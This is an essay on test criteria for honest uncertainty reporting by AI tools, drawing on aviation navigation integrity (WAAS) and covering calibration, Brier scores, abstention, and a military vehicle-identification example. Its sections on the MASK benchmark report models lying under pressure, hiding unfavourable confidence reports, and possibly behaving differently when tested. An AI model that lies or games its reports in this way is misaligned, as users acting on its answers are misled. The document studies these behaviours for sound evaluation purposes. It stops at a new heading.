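GPS alone is not dependable enough to guide an airliner close to the ground, because a faulty satellite can produce a large error without a prompt warning. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) therefore runs the Wide Area Augmentation System (WAAS), in which 38 ground stations check the GPS signals. The textbook chapter *Satellite Based Augmentation Systems (SBAS)* explains that WAAS broadcasts corrections to aircraft, along with bounds on how wrong the corrections might be. The aircraft's receiver combines those bounds with the positions of the satellites to calculate a bound on its own error.

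Engineers refer to the trustworthiness of this bound as integrity, and define it with four terms:

- The protection level is the receiver's bound on its own position error. In FAA's *WAAS Terms and Definitions*, the vertical protection level is the distance above or below the true position within which the indicated position is assured to lie.
- The alert limit is the largest protection level that a procedure allows. For a common type of approach with vertical guidance, it is 50 meters vertically and 40 meters horizontally.
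- The time to alert is the longest that a dangerous error may last before the pilot gets a warning. WAAS allows six seconds.
- Hazardously misleading information exists when the true error exceeds the protection level for longer than the time to alert.

The receiver can compare the protection level with the alert limit, but it has no access to the true error. With a vertical limit of 50 meters, four outcomes are possible:

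| True error | Protection level | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 3 meters | 33 meters | The approach goes ahead, and the bound is true |
| 3 meters | 60 meters | The pilot loses vertical guidance, although the position was accurate |
| 70 meters | 80 meters | The pilot loses vertical guidance, and the bound is true |
| 40 meters | 33 meters | The approach goes ahead on a false bound |

Only the 40-meter error is hazardously misleading, even though it is smaller than the 70-meter error and still within the alert limit. The criterion covers whether the receiver's report is true, and a separate requirement covers the accuracy of the position. A drafter could copy this separation directly into a criterion on honest reporting.

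### One landing approach

Walter, Enge and DeCleene (2012), in *Integrity Lessons from the WAAS Integrity Performance Panel*, give figures for a receiver that is using eight satellites. For each satellite, the receiver has a cautious estimate of the standard deviation of the distance error, σ, and a multiplier, s, which depends mainly on where the satellites are in the sky. The multiplier converts an error in the measured distance to that satellite into an error in the aircraft's height. The receiver combines them as follows:

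vertical protection level = 5.33 × √[(s₁σ₁)² + (s₂σ₂)² + … + (s₈σ₈)²]

The factor of 5.33 comes from the allowed risk. If errors follow a bell curve, about one in ten million falls more than 5.33 standard deviations from the center. In this example the squares add up to 39.0, so the combined standard deviation is 6.25 meters and the protection level is 33.3 meters. That is below the 50-meter limit, so the pilot can begin the approach.

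Partway down, the aircraft loses the signal from a satellite near the horizon. The remaining seven satellites give a weaker fix, and the protection level rises to 48.6 meters. The pilot can still descend to 250 feet above the ground, but must then abort the landing if the runway isn't in sight. A stricter procedure allows descent to 200 feet but limits the protection level to 35 meters, so a pilot flying it would have lost vertical guidance when the signal was lost.

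If another satellite, number 6, has a hidden error of 25 meters, the fault shifts the indicated height by only 4 meters while all eight satellites are in use, because the satellite's multiplier is 0.162. When the low satellite drops out, the multiplier rises to 2.005 and the height error grows to 50 meters. This error exceeds the protection level, so the receiver's bound is now false, though nothing in its earlier position would have suggested a problem.

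WAAS guards against this by checking each satellite's signal as well as the resulting position. A 25-meter error is more than ten times the standard deviation for satellite 6, so the ground stations would easily detect it. WAAS would then have six seconds to alert the pilot, during which an aircraft descending at 700 feet per minute would drop 70 feet.

### Arguing for one in ten million

The international standard allows hazardously misleading information in at most two of every ten million approaches of this kind. An FAA study panel assigned half of that risk, or one in ten million, to vertical errors. It also limited false alerts from the aircraft's own fault checks to four in a million per 15-second interval, or about one in 25,000 over a 150-second approach. The panel was willing to accept some 400 false alerts for each misleading bound, presumably because a false alert usually leads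 to a second attempt at landing, while a misleading bound could lead to the loss of the aircraft.

The military's Joint Precision Approach and Landing System guides aircraft landing on ships, where the runway moves. Its official integrity figures are not readily available to the public, so the example here is the civil system.

No flight test could confirm a risk as small as one event in ten million approaches. According to GPS World, analysts can check a 95 percent bound with hundreds or thousands of independent samples, but at 150 seconds per approach, this risk equals one event in 47.5 years. By the usual calculation for a test with no failures, confirming it with 95 percent confidence would take about 30 million approaches, or 142 years of continuous approaches at one receiver.

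More receivers would shorten the wait but would not solve the problem, because the limit applies to each approach, not to the average. Suppose 1 percent of approaches occur during severe disturbances in the ionosphere, the electrically charged layer of the upper atmosphere that delays GPS signals. If the risk on those approaches were one in 100,000 and the risk on all others were zero, the average would meet the limit of one in ten million, but passengers who flew during a disturbance would face 100 times the permitted risk.

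The FAA therefore relies on a reasoned case, which it began to build after concerns arose in 1999 about the original WAAS design. A panel of experts from government, industry and universities began meeting in early 2000 and, over two years, changed several components that could not be shown to have the required integrity. Walter and colleagues describe the panel's work and regard threat models as its most important lesson.

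A threat model describes one thing that could make the bound false, how large its effect could be and how likely it is. These threats include satellite clock errors, distorted signals, the ionosphere, reflections from nearby buildings and errors in WAAS itself. Each threat gets a share of the total permitted risk. Engineers must then show that the system stays within that share, even when a fault is just too small for the monitors to detect.

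Most navigation errors follow a bell curve closely, but large errors are often more common than the curve predicts because the data mix calm and disturbed conditions. The engineers therefore assume a wider curve, and the broadcast bounds are about three times as large as ordinary errors would require. They also gather data in the worst conditions they can find, such as the peak of the 11-year solar cycle. The panel's rules let them average over an event only if it is rare and nobody can predict or observe it. They can average over the onset of an ionospheric storm, but once a storm is under way, the bound must hold during it.

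Nobody can measure the true distribution of errors at the one-in-ten-million level. Walter and colleagues acknowledge that a body of experts therefore has to accept the model based on physical knowledge, data and simulation. This final step is a judgment, but it has far more support than an evaluator's impression of a field test.

### How well the case has held up

Operating data for WAAS are reassuring. The textbook chapter on augmentation systems counts five clock or orbit faults in GPS satellites since 2008, one of which caused errors of more than 400 meters. When the faulty satellites were in view of WAAS, it corrected the small errors and warned users about the rest.

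The FAA's *Wide Area Augmentation System Performance Analysis Report* (2026) compares actual errors with the protection levels meant to bound them at sites across North America from October to December 2025. For approaches within the 50-meter limit, the vertical error never exceeded about a third of the protection level. The largest vertical error, 11.1 meters, occurred at Iqaluit in northern Canada while the ionosphere was disturbed and the protection level was about 45 meters.

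Such cautious bounds make the service available less often. Guidance down to 200 feet was available 100 percent of the time in Atlanta, but only 92.6 percent in Iqaluit and 87.5 percent in Mexico City. Pilots in the latter two cities sometimes lost guidance that would have been accurate, which the FAA accepts in exchange for bounds that hold.

Test results that show no unsafe errors can also mislead evaluators. Walter and colleagues simulated a single faulty satellite in each of 3,724 arrangements. With every satellite in use, all the errors stayed within their bounds. After the researchers removed some satellites, the same faults produced clearly unsafe errors. An evaluator who had seen only the first results would have passed a system that could mislead a pilot after losing one signal.

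The case also depends on a complete list of threats, and an enemy can create new ones. Garmin's *GPS Jamming and GPS Spoofing* (2026) warns pilots that false signals can take over a receiver without detection and cause misleading guidance for as long as they continue. An attacker could also forge the correction messages. Inside GNSS's *What Simple Measures Can Be Taken to Limit the Potential Impact* describes the resulting errors as large and unbounded, and notes that the forger doesn't have to overpower any existing signal. The one-in-ten-million figure covers only the faults in the threat models, and a military user can't assume that an opponent's attacks will be among them.

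### Reported and actual target location error

Military targeting equipment raises the same issue at probabilities that testers can check. Target location error is the distance between a target's actual position and the coordinates a device gives for it. A device may also report a radius that should contain the true position 90 percent of the time. Operators can ask for a second measurement if the radius is 50 meters, but they have little reason to if it is 10 meters.

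Testers can check a claimed 90 percent radius with targets at surveyed positions. If a device reported a 10-meter radius for each of 40 targets, but the true position was inside the circle only 28 times, those 40 measurements would be enough to reject the claim. A device with an accurate 90 percent radius would do that badly less than once in 2,000 such tests. A criterion on an AI tool's confidence would be much easier to verify at the 90 percent level than at the level of a landing system.

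### What carries over to a learned model

Testers could score a language model's warnings much as they score a built-in test, by measuring the share of its wrong answers that it marked as doubtful and the share of its warnings that fell on right answers. The V-22 is a good reason to set a minimum for the first and a maximum for the second from the start.

In navigation, the receiver computes the protection level and the procedure sets the alert limit, so the same bound can be good enough for one landing and too loose for another. Similarly, a tool would report its uncertainty, and the mission would determine how much the user could accept. An answer adequate for planning a patrol might be too uncertain for approving a strike. The equivalent of hazardously misleading information would be a wrong answer that the tool reports with enough confidence for the user to act on it.

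The argument for very low probabilities does not apply to language models. Navigation engineers know the geometry, so they can calculate that a 25-meter fault in one satellite will produce a 50-meter error in height, but nobody can do a similar calculation for a language model. There is no agreed list of the conditions that lead a model to give a wrong answer with high confidence, and no known multiplier that converts a change in the wording of a question into a change in the error. Testers can therefore claim only the failure rates they can observe. If a model answered 10,000 varied questions without a confident error, they could claim a rate below about 0.03 percent at 95 percent confidence. That is 3,000 times the limit for a landing approach, and it would apply only to questions like the ones they asked.

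Navigation's error model also relies on more than physics. Walter and colleagues concede that scientists don't fully understand the ionosphere, and that the threat models for it depend heavily on data, with a large safety margin. An AI developer could likewise collect a tool's mistakes and widen its stated uncertainty to cover them. This is reasonable for a narrow tool. If a tool only identifies vehicles in pictures from a known camera, the drafters can list fog, darkness, camouflage and unfamiliar vehicles, and test each one. A general chatbot is much harder to cover. Engineers know roughly when the solar cycle will peak and can collect data then, but they have no comparable guide to the questions a chatbot's users will ask next year.

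WAAS also has a safety processor, separate from the one that calculates the corrections, that independently screens the data and sets the bounds. Most language models lack such a safeguard. When a language model writes out its confidence, the same network usually produces both the answer and the confidence, so a single flaw can make both wrong.

Asking a chatbot the same question five times and comparing the answers can miss an error, because the chatbot may repeat the same mistake each time. The FAA study panel pointed out that if every GPS satellite's data relied on the same wrong value for the Earth's orientation, all the signals would agree on a false position and a consistency check would not detect the error. A test and evaluation master plan could instead require a separate program to compare the chatbot's answers with source documents, although testers would then also have to measure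 that program's missed errors and false alarms.

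## Honest reporting of uncertainty as a measurable property

Nobody can calculate a language model's errors in advance as engineers do for a navigation receiver, so testers have to compare its reports of uncertainty with what turns out to be true. "Honest about its uncertainty" is too loose a phrase for that comparison. It covers at least four properties, and a tool can have any of them without the others:

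- Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and the observed frequency of being right. A calibrated tool is right in about 80 percent of the cases where it reports 80 percent.
- Discrimination is how well the stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.
- Abstention is declining to answer when the tool doesn't know.
- Statement–belief agreement is consistency between what a model states and what it otherwise treats as true, for example when nobody is pressing it for a particular answer.

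The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook for developmental testers lists "calibrated trust" among the areas where testing can prevent costly rework. Trust is calibrated when users rely on a system as much as its performance warrants, which is hard if the system's own reports are uninformative. The guidebook leaves the testing of generative AI to later releases, so for now drafters have to take their measures from research.

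### Measuring calibration

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains calibration with a weather forecaster. A minimal requirement is that the average forecast matches the share of rainy days. A forecaster could meet it by giving a 90 percent chance of rain on half of the days and 10 percent on the rest, even if it rained on half of the days in each group. In 1982 the statistician A. P. Dawid set a stricter standard, which requires rain on about 30 percent of the days with a 30 percent forecast, and a matching share for every other number the forecaster uses.

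To apply this standard to a tool, testers sort its answers into bins by stated confidence and average the gaps:

expected calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − cₖ|

Here N is the number of answers, nₖ is the number in bin k, aₖ is the share of those that are right, and cₖ is their mean stated confidence. Suppose a tool identifies vehicles in 200 pictures. (The tool and its figures are invented.)

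| Stated confidence | Pictures | Mean confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–69 percent | 40 | 60 percent | 55 percent | 5 points |
| 70–89 percent | 60 | 80 percent | 70 percent | 10 points |
| 90–100 percent | 100 | 96 percent | 84 percent | 12 points |

The expected calibration error is 0.2 × 5 + 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 12 = 10 points. Some researchers square the gaps before averaging and then take the square root, which gives large gaps more weight. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a test of 398 research-level proofs in computer science, uses this root mean square version. The vehicle tool's root mean square calibration error is 10.3 points.

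A plan should name the formula and the number of answers per bin, because chance alone produces gaps. If a bin holds 20 answers and the tool's true accuracy is 70 percent, the observed accuracy will typically differ from it by about 8 points. With 500 answers, the typical difference is under 2 points. A threshold of 5 points would therefore fail many well-calibrated tools in a small test.

### Two calibrated tools, one of them useful

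Suppose one tool reports 70 percent confidence in every answer and is right 70 percent of the time. Another reports 90 percent confidence in half of its answers and 50 percent in the rest, and is right at those rates. Both have zero calibration error and are right 70 percent of the time overall.

A user might have 100 answers, 30 of them wrong, and time to check only 50. The tool that always reports 70 percent doesn't show which answers are more likely to be wrong, so checking 50 at random finds about 15 of the errors. With the other tool, the user can check the 50 answers marked 50 percent and find about 25.

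The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, reflects this difference. It is the average squared distance between the stated confidence p and the outcome y, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower scores are better. The constant tool scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The other tool scores 0.09 on the cases marked 90 percent and 0.25 on those marked 50 percent, for an average of 0.17.

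In 1973 another meteorologist, Allan Murphy, split the score into three parts. If all the answers in bin k carry the same confidence pₖ, and a is the share of right answers overall, then:

Brier score = Σ (nₖ / N)(pₖ − aₖ)² − Σ (nₖ / N)(aₖ − a)² + a(1 − a)

Murphy called the three parts of the Brier score reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so zero is best, and it equals the square of the root mean square calibration error. Resolution measures how much the share of right answers varies between bins, and higher resolution lowers the score. Uncertainty depends only on how often the tool is right.

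The table adds an overconfident tool, which reports 99 percent where it is right 90 percent of the time and 80 percent where it is right half the time:

| Stated confidence | Miscalibration | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 percent every time | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90 or 50 percent | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 99 or 80 percent | 0.049 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.219 |

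The overconfident tool has the worst score, but it sorts its answers exactly as well as the best tool. If engineers relabel 99 as 90 and 80 as 50, the two tools become identical. Relabeling cannot improve how the constant tool sorts its answers, because it gives them all the same label. A test report should therefore give the parts of the score as well as the total.

The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) is a common measure of discrimination alone. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The constant tool has an AUROC of 0.5, which is chance level, and the other two have 0.74.

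A major advantage of the Brier score over calibration error is that a tool can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. If an answer has a chance p of being right and the tool reports q, the expected score is (q − p)² + p(1 − p), which is lowest when q equals p. But the score also rewards accuracy. A tool that is right 95 percent of the time and always reports 95 percent scores 0.0475, so it could pass a threshold on the Brier score alone even though its reports don't help anyone find its errors.

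### Calibration that fails at night

Suppose the vehicle tool reports 80 percent confidence for each of 300 pictures. It is right in 180 of 200 daytime pictures (90 percent) and 60 of 100 nighttime pictures (60 percent). Overall it is right in 240 of 300, or 80 percent, so its calibration error is zero, but a patrol that uses it after dark will get wrong answers twice as often as the reported confidence implies.

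The tool is calibrated by Dawid's definition, so the definition needs a supplement. As WAAS engineers require for rare events, the stated confidence should hold under any condition that users can tell is present, such as darkness. The plan should list these conditions in advance and require calibration in each, because an evaluator who searches for poorly calibrated subgroups afterward will always find a few by chance.

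Each condition also needs enough data. If the test had included only ten night pictures and the tool had identified six correctly, the result would prove little, because a tool with a true accuracy of 80 percent would get six or fewer right in about 12 percent of such tests.

### What "likely" means

Chatbots often express doubt in words, and testers can't score a word until someone gives it a value. US intelligence analysts already have a standard for this. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, they must express likelihood with one of two sets of terms:

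| Term | Alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5 percent |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20 percent |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45 percent |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55 percent |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80 percent |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95 percent |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99 percent |

This table makes "likely" testable. If a tool marks 100 identifications as likely and 70 are right, it has used the word correctly. The tool would also pass with 57 or 78 right, so an officer who needs to be at least 75 percent sure before acting can't tell from the word alone whether an identification meets that threshold. Requiring a number next to the word removes the ambiguity.

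The directive also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from an analyst's confidence, which depends on the strength of the evidence behind the judgment. For example, an analyst can have high confidence that a coin has an even chance of landing heads. Analysts may not combine the two in one sentence. AI researchers usually use "confidence" to mean what ODNI calls likelihood, so a plan that both communities will read has to define "confidence".

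Without such rules, a model's hedging is a poor guide to whether its answer is right. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged without being asked to on about 25 percent of wrong answers and 11 percent of right ones. Hedged answers were wrong 64 percent of the time, but unhedged answers were still wrong 40 percent of the time. Hedging predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, barely above the 0.5 expected from chance.

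Some of the questions left out information needed to answer them, such as who or what they were about. Models answered these questions 471 times, and 52 percent of the answers were wrong. They first stated an assumption or pointed out the missing information in only 27 of the answers. Without that warning, a user could easily act on an answer without noticing that it was about something else.

### Confidence that is too low

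A tool can also understate its confidence. If it reports 60 percent confidence in answers that are right 90 percent of the time, its calibration error is 30 points, the same as if the figures were reversed. But the direction matters to users, because overstated confidence leads them to act on errors, while understated confidence leads them to check or discard good answers.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models and one human tester on questions that included some with unknowable answers. On those, the models tended to understate their confidence, reporting 25 percent, the chance of guessing correctly among four options, even though they were right far more often. *ConfidenceBench* considers modest underconfidence preferable to overconfidence in most uses. That seems right for a tool that drafts summaries, but not for one that warns of attack. If a radar shows a 40 percent chance of a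 drone for contacts that are drones 90 percent of the time, the crew may wait when it should fire. A plan can set separate limits for overconfidence and underconfidence.

Calibration can miss another form of understatement. A tool that reports 70 percent confidence in every answer and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, even if it contains the information to sort its answers into a 90 percent group and a 50 percent group. To detect this, testers could ask each question several times and measure how consistent the answers are, or read the model's internal probabilities if the vendor allows it. If either signal separates right from wrong answers better than the stated confidence does, the tool's reports leave out useful information.

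Repeated answers are an imperfect measure of uncertainty, even for a model trained to predict its own accuracy. In *LLMs Learn Different Forms of Metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) trained ten open-weight models to predict, before answering multiple-choice questions, whether they would be right. On questions close to the training data, the models' predictions tracked their accuracy. In other domains, the predictions tracked how consistently the model would give the same answer, whether or not it was correct. A vendor could therefore train a tool that looks well calibrated on familiar questions but still makes confident errors elsewhere. Testers need mission-related questions that the vendor hasn't seen.

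### Declining to answer

A model can report uncertainty instead of guessing, but the usual way of grading models discourages this. Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave a different wrong date each time.

Kalai and colleagues attribute such errors to two stages of training. In pretraining, a model learns to reproduce the patterns of a large body of text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't infer one it hasn't learned. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, they expect the pretrained model to get at least 20 percent of birthdays wrong. A model that answered only from a fixed database and otherwise declined would never hallucinate, so this doesn't hold for all models.

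Companies then refine the model, and Kalai and colleagues argue that benchmarks encourage guessing at this stage. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know," so a guess could raise a model's score but never lower it. The logic is sound, but the paper doesn't report an experiment showing how much hallucination would fall if the grading changed.

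Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the instructions. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t / (1 − t) points. If the chance of being right is p, answering has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero only when p is greater than t. A target of 50 percent gives a penalty of 1 point, 75 percent gives 3, and 90 percent gives 9. (The paper prints 2 for the 75 percent target, but its own formula gives 3.) Testers can put the same questions to a tool at several targets. As the target rises, the tool should answer fewer questions, and at a target of 90 percent at least nine in ten of the answers it does give should be right.

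Kalai and colleagues say that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the real harm it causes, but that this is impractical because the harm depends on the application. They are right about general benchmarks, but an operational test concerns one application with known users and missions, so its drafters can estimate the harm.

The scoring rule can reverse a comparison. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a company post, compares two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions:

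| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24 percent | 75 percent | 1 percent |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22 percent | 26 percent | 52 percent |

The older o4-mini has higher accuracy than the newer model but makes almost three times as many errors. With a penalty of 1 point per error, o4-mini scores −51 and the newer model scores −4.

The same trade-off appears among the newest models. AA-Omniscience, a test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, is scored as the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The original version had 6,000 questions in six fields. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, the best score was 4.8 when the test was introduced, and GPT-6 Astra later reached 44. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a harder version that drops the questions that had become too easy, ranks Google's Gemini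 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68 percent. Its net score of 46 implies that about 22 percent of its answers were wrong, and that it declined or only partly answered the remaining 10 percent or so. Gemini 4 Carbon's published figures imply that it was right about 59 percent of the time and wrong about 5 percent. With a penalty of 9 points per error, Carbon would still score about 18, while Fable 5.1 would fall to −130. This comparison is a little unfair to Fable 5.1, which might have declined more often if its instructions had mentioned such a penalty.

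A limit on wrong answers needs to be paired with a minimum for correct ones, because a model can also achieve a low error rate by declining too often. Artificial Analysis reports that Gemini 4 Argon gave a wrong answer in only 4 percent of the cases where it didn't give the right one. But its net score was no higher than 46, so it can't have answered more than about half of the questions correctly. On the original version, MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, at 1 percent.

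### Stated confidence in recent models

Several benchmarks require models to state their confidence as a number. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of expert-level academic questions, had models give a confidence from 0 to 100 percent with each answer. All of the models had low accuracy and high calibration error, often giving wrong answers with high confidence. The exam excluded questions that leading models could already answer, which selects for cases where confidence is misplaced. The results therefore show how models behave on questions near the limit of their knowledge, and probably overstate miscalibration on routine questions.

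Some of the measured overconfidence also came from flawed exam questions or answer keys, which caused correct answers to be marked wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) checked and revised the questions, then tested eight models. On the full set, Gemini 3 Pro's calibration error fell from 56 to 49 points and its accuracy rose from 40 to 48 percent. On the revised questions alone, its calibration error fell from 74 to 45 points. Wrong labels could have the same effect in a military test. If 5 percent of the surveyed vehicle labels are wrong, a tool that is actually right 99 percent of the time will appear to be right about 94 percent.

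Even so, an error of 49 points is very large, and later models haven't eliminated the problem. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) asked models from six companies for their confidence and found that they routinely reported 90 to 100 percent but were right much less often. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put almost all of its answers in that range. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 spread its answers more widely, which at least makes discrimination possible. Fourteen wrong answers came without a confidence figure, and the paper's analysis of wrong answers excluded them. A test plan should decide in advance how to score missing reports, because otherwise a tool could improve its record by omitting the ones that would count against it.

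*ConfidenceBench* gives a more favorable picture. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, slightly better than the human tester's 0.105, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest accuracy at 82.7 percent. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random among four options and reporting 25 percent confidence. *ConfidenceBench* describes the model with the best Brier score as the best calibrated, although that score also depends on accuracy and discrimination. The human baseline is also limited because it comes from one person. That person was right 70.5 percent of the time, so reporting 70.5 percent confidence on every question would have scored 0.208. The actual score was about half that, which means the person's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones well.

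Medical imaging is closer to a military recognition task. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, a benchmark from Ashoka University in India that gave 16 models 200 radiology cases. Models rated their confidence from 0 to 4 and could answer "I don't know." A panel of radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000, and the highest-scoring model, Claude Fable 5, got 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was the best at handing cases to a human. Several models would have scored much higher if they had declined to answer more often.

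RadLE's scoring may have a flaw that drafters should avoid and that the Brier score doesn't have. A wrong answer at high confidence loses as many points as a right one gains. If lower confidence levels work the same way with fewer points, a model does best by reporting maximum confidence whenever it is more likely right than wrong. The score would then reward a model for treating a 60 percent chance of being right as certainty.

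### Statements that contradict a model's other answers

All of these measures compare a report with the truth, so they can't distinguish a model that is mistaken from one that gives a false answer after giving the correct one elsewhere. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tests for that difference.

Each of their 1,500 examples contains a factual proposition, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent, and a prompt that gives the model a reason to answer falsely. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) summarizes the six kinds of pressure, which include pressing a model to stand by an earlier falsehood, invent statistics and continue a draft that already contains falsehoods.

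The researchers also asked the model about the same proposition three times in neutral terms, and added two indirect questions for yes-or-no propositions. If the neutral answers agreed, the researchers treated them as the model's belief. Another language model sorted the answers, and a program then compared them. The researchers counted a statement made under pressure as a lie if it contradicted that belief.

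Grok 2 lied in 63 percent of examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. No model gave an explicitly honest answer in more than 46 percent of examples. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (correlation 0.87) but tended to be less honest (correlation −0.60). These models date from early 2025 or before, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The finding that accuracy and honesty can move in opposite directions is more likely to still hold, and is a reason to measure them separately.

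MASK's score has two limits that would matter if it were used in a criterion. Evasive answers don't count as lies, so a model could get a perfect score by evading every question. The automated sorting also matched human labels in only 86.4 percent of 150 checked examples, which is too imprecise to distinguish two models whose scores differ by a few points.

The benchmark also covers facts and avoids prompts that would make the model less certain, so it doesn't test reports of uncertainty. Testers could adapt the method. They might show a tool a blurred picture and ask neutrally for the chance that it shows a tank, then ask again after telling it that the commander is impatient and wants a definite answer. If the tool reports 60 percent the first time and 95 percent the second, the 35-point increase came from the pressure, because the picture was the same.

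### Whether honesty requires intent

One can accept all of these measures and still deny that any of them measures honesty. Lying requires an intent to deceive, which is why people who are honestly mistaken aren't liars, but testers observe only outputs. Ren and colleagues include intent in their definition, under which a model lies if it makes a statement that differs from its belief "with the intent of causing a receiver to believe" the statement.

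The test used by Ren and colleagues doesn't check for intent, however. They explain that they built intent into the examples by choosing situations in which a false answer would plausibly deceive someone. They also asked GPT-4o afterward, with the pressure removed, whether it had lied, and its replies matched their labels in 83.6 percent of cases. This supports the labels but is weak evidence of intent, since the replies come from the same model and may also be fitted to the prompt.

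A behavioral definition drops the requirement. Under it, a tool reports its uncertainty honestly if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, helps users tell right answers from wrong ones, and stays the same when only the pressure changes. The two definitions give different verdicts:

| Case | Mental definition | Behavioral definition |
|---|---|---|
| The tool reports 95 percent in every setting but is right 60 percent of the time | Honest but mistaken | Fails |
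| It reports 60 percent when asked neutrally and 95 percent under pressure | Dishonest only if it meant to mislead | Fails |
| It is disposed to mislead, but nothing in the test triggers this | Dishonest | Passes |

For a purchase decision, the behavioral definition is better for judging a tool that is mistaken. A patrol that trusts a false 95 percent figure is in the same danger regardless of any intent behind it, and Navy testers could count the V-22's false alarms without considering intent. The definition does stretch the ordinary meaning of "honest," since it would also apply to a faulty fuel gauge. Drafters who dislike that can write "accurate and consistent reporting of uncertainty" without changing what testers measure.

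The objection is much stronger for the tool that passes although it is disposed to mislead. People care about intent partly because it predicts behavior. Someone who wants to deceive will look for new opportunities, while someone who made a mistake will usually welcome a correction. A behavioral pass covers only the situations that testers tried, and even those results could be unreliable if the model behaves differently under test. But a mental definition doesn't solve this problem, because nobody has a validated way to read a model's intent. Its advocates would have to infer intent from behavior in varied situations, the same evidence the behavioral definition uses.

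Recording error and contradiction separately is still useful because they need different repairs. If a tool reports 95 percent confidence in every setting and is right 60 percent of the time, engineers can relabel the 95 as 60. If it reports 95 percent only when an impatient commander asks, a relabeling that corrects those reports would distort the ones it gives at other times, so engineers have to remove the effect of the pressure itself.

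## A critical issue on uncertainty reporting, worked through

Suppose the Army wants to buy an assistant that identifies vehicles in drone pictures for an infantry brigade's imagery analysts. The assistant attaches a confidence of 90, 70 or 50 percent to each identification. An analyst can report the vehicle at once or first ask a colleague to check the picture. After a report, the brigade sends another drone for a closer look. A check takes about ten minutes, and a wrong report wastes about an hour of drone time. The example and its test results are invented.

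### Three ways to word it

"Is the tool honest?" is short, and "yes" is the favorable answer, but the question breaks most of the other drafting rules. One evaluator might check whether the tool's confidence matches its accuracy, another whether it declines to answer when it should, and both could claim to have settled the issue. The question also leaves out the people who use the tool, so the brigade wouldn't learn from a "no" what it would be unable to do.

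"Does the tool report its own uncertainty honestly?" is better because it concerns statements that testers can score. However, an engineer with a few thousand labeled pictures could answer it without meeting an analyst, which suggests that it is a specification rephrased as a question. The word "honestly" could also start an argument about intent that the brigade doesn't need to settle. Changing it to "accurately" would avoid that argument, but the answer would then be "yes" even for a tool that helped no one because it reported 70 percent for every vehicle and was right 70 percent of the time.

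"Can analysts rely on the tool's stated confidence when deciding whether to act?" puts the users and their decision first. The tool that always reports 70 percent would fail. The remaining weakness is the word "act," which could mean sending a drone or ordering a strike. The drafters can fix this by naming the decision. In the Army's format, the entry might be:

- Issue: Can the brigade's imagery analysts rely on the tool's stated confidence when deciding which vehicles to report without a second look?
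- Scope: Analysts who have taken the standard course work normal shifts with the usual flow of pictures. The pictures come from the brigade's own drones, by day and by night, and show vehicles in the open and partly hidden. They include the decoys and vehicle types that the threat assessment predicts, and the supplier has seen none of them. A report leads to a closer look, never directly to a strike.
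- Criteria: In each condition, identifications marked 90 percent are right at least 90 percent of the time. Analysts lose less time to second looks and wrong reports than they would by checking every picture.
- Rationale: At 90 percent, ten unchecked reports save 100 minutes of checking and waste 60 minutes of drone time. At 80 percent they waste 120 minutes, so the analysts would do better to check everything.

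The rationale depends on a simple calculation. If a check always catches the mistake, and a minute of drone time is worth as much as a minute of an analyst's time, then

lowest hit rate worth trusting = 1 − (cost of a check / cost of a wrong report) = 1 − 10/60 = 83 percent

A wrong strike would be far worse than a lost hour of drone time, so the same formula would give a required figure very close to 100 percent. The scope therefore excludes strikes.

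### How people use a stated confidence

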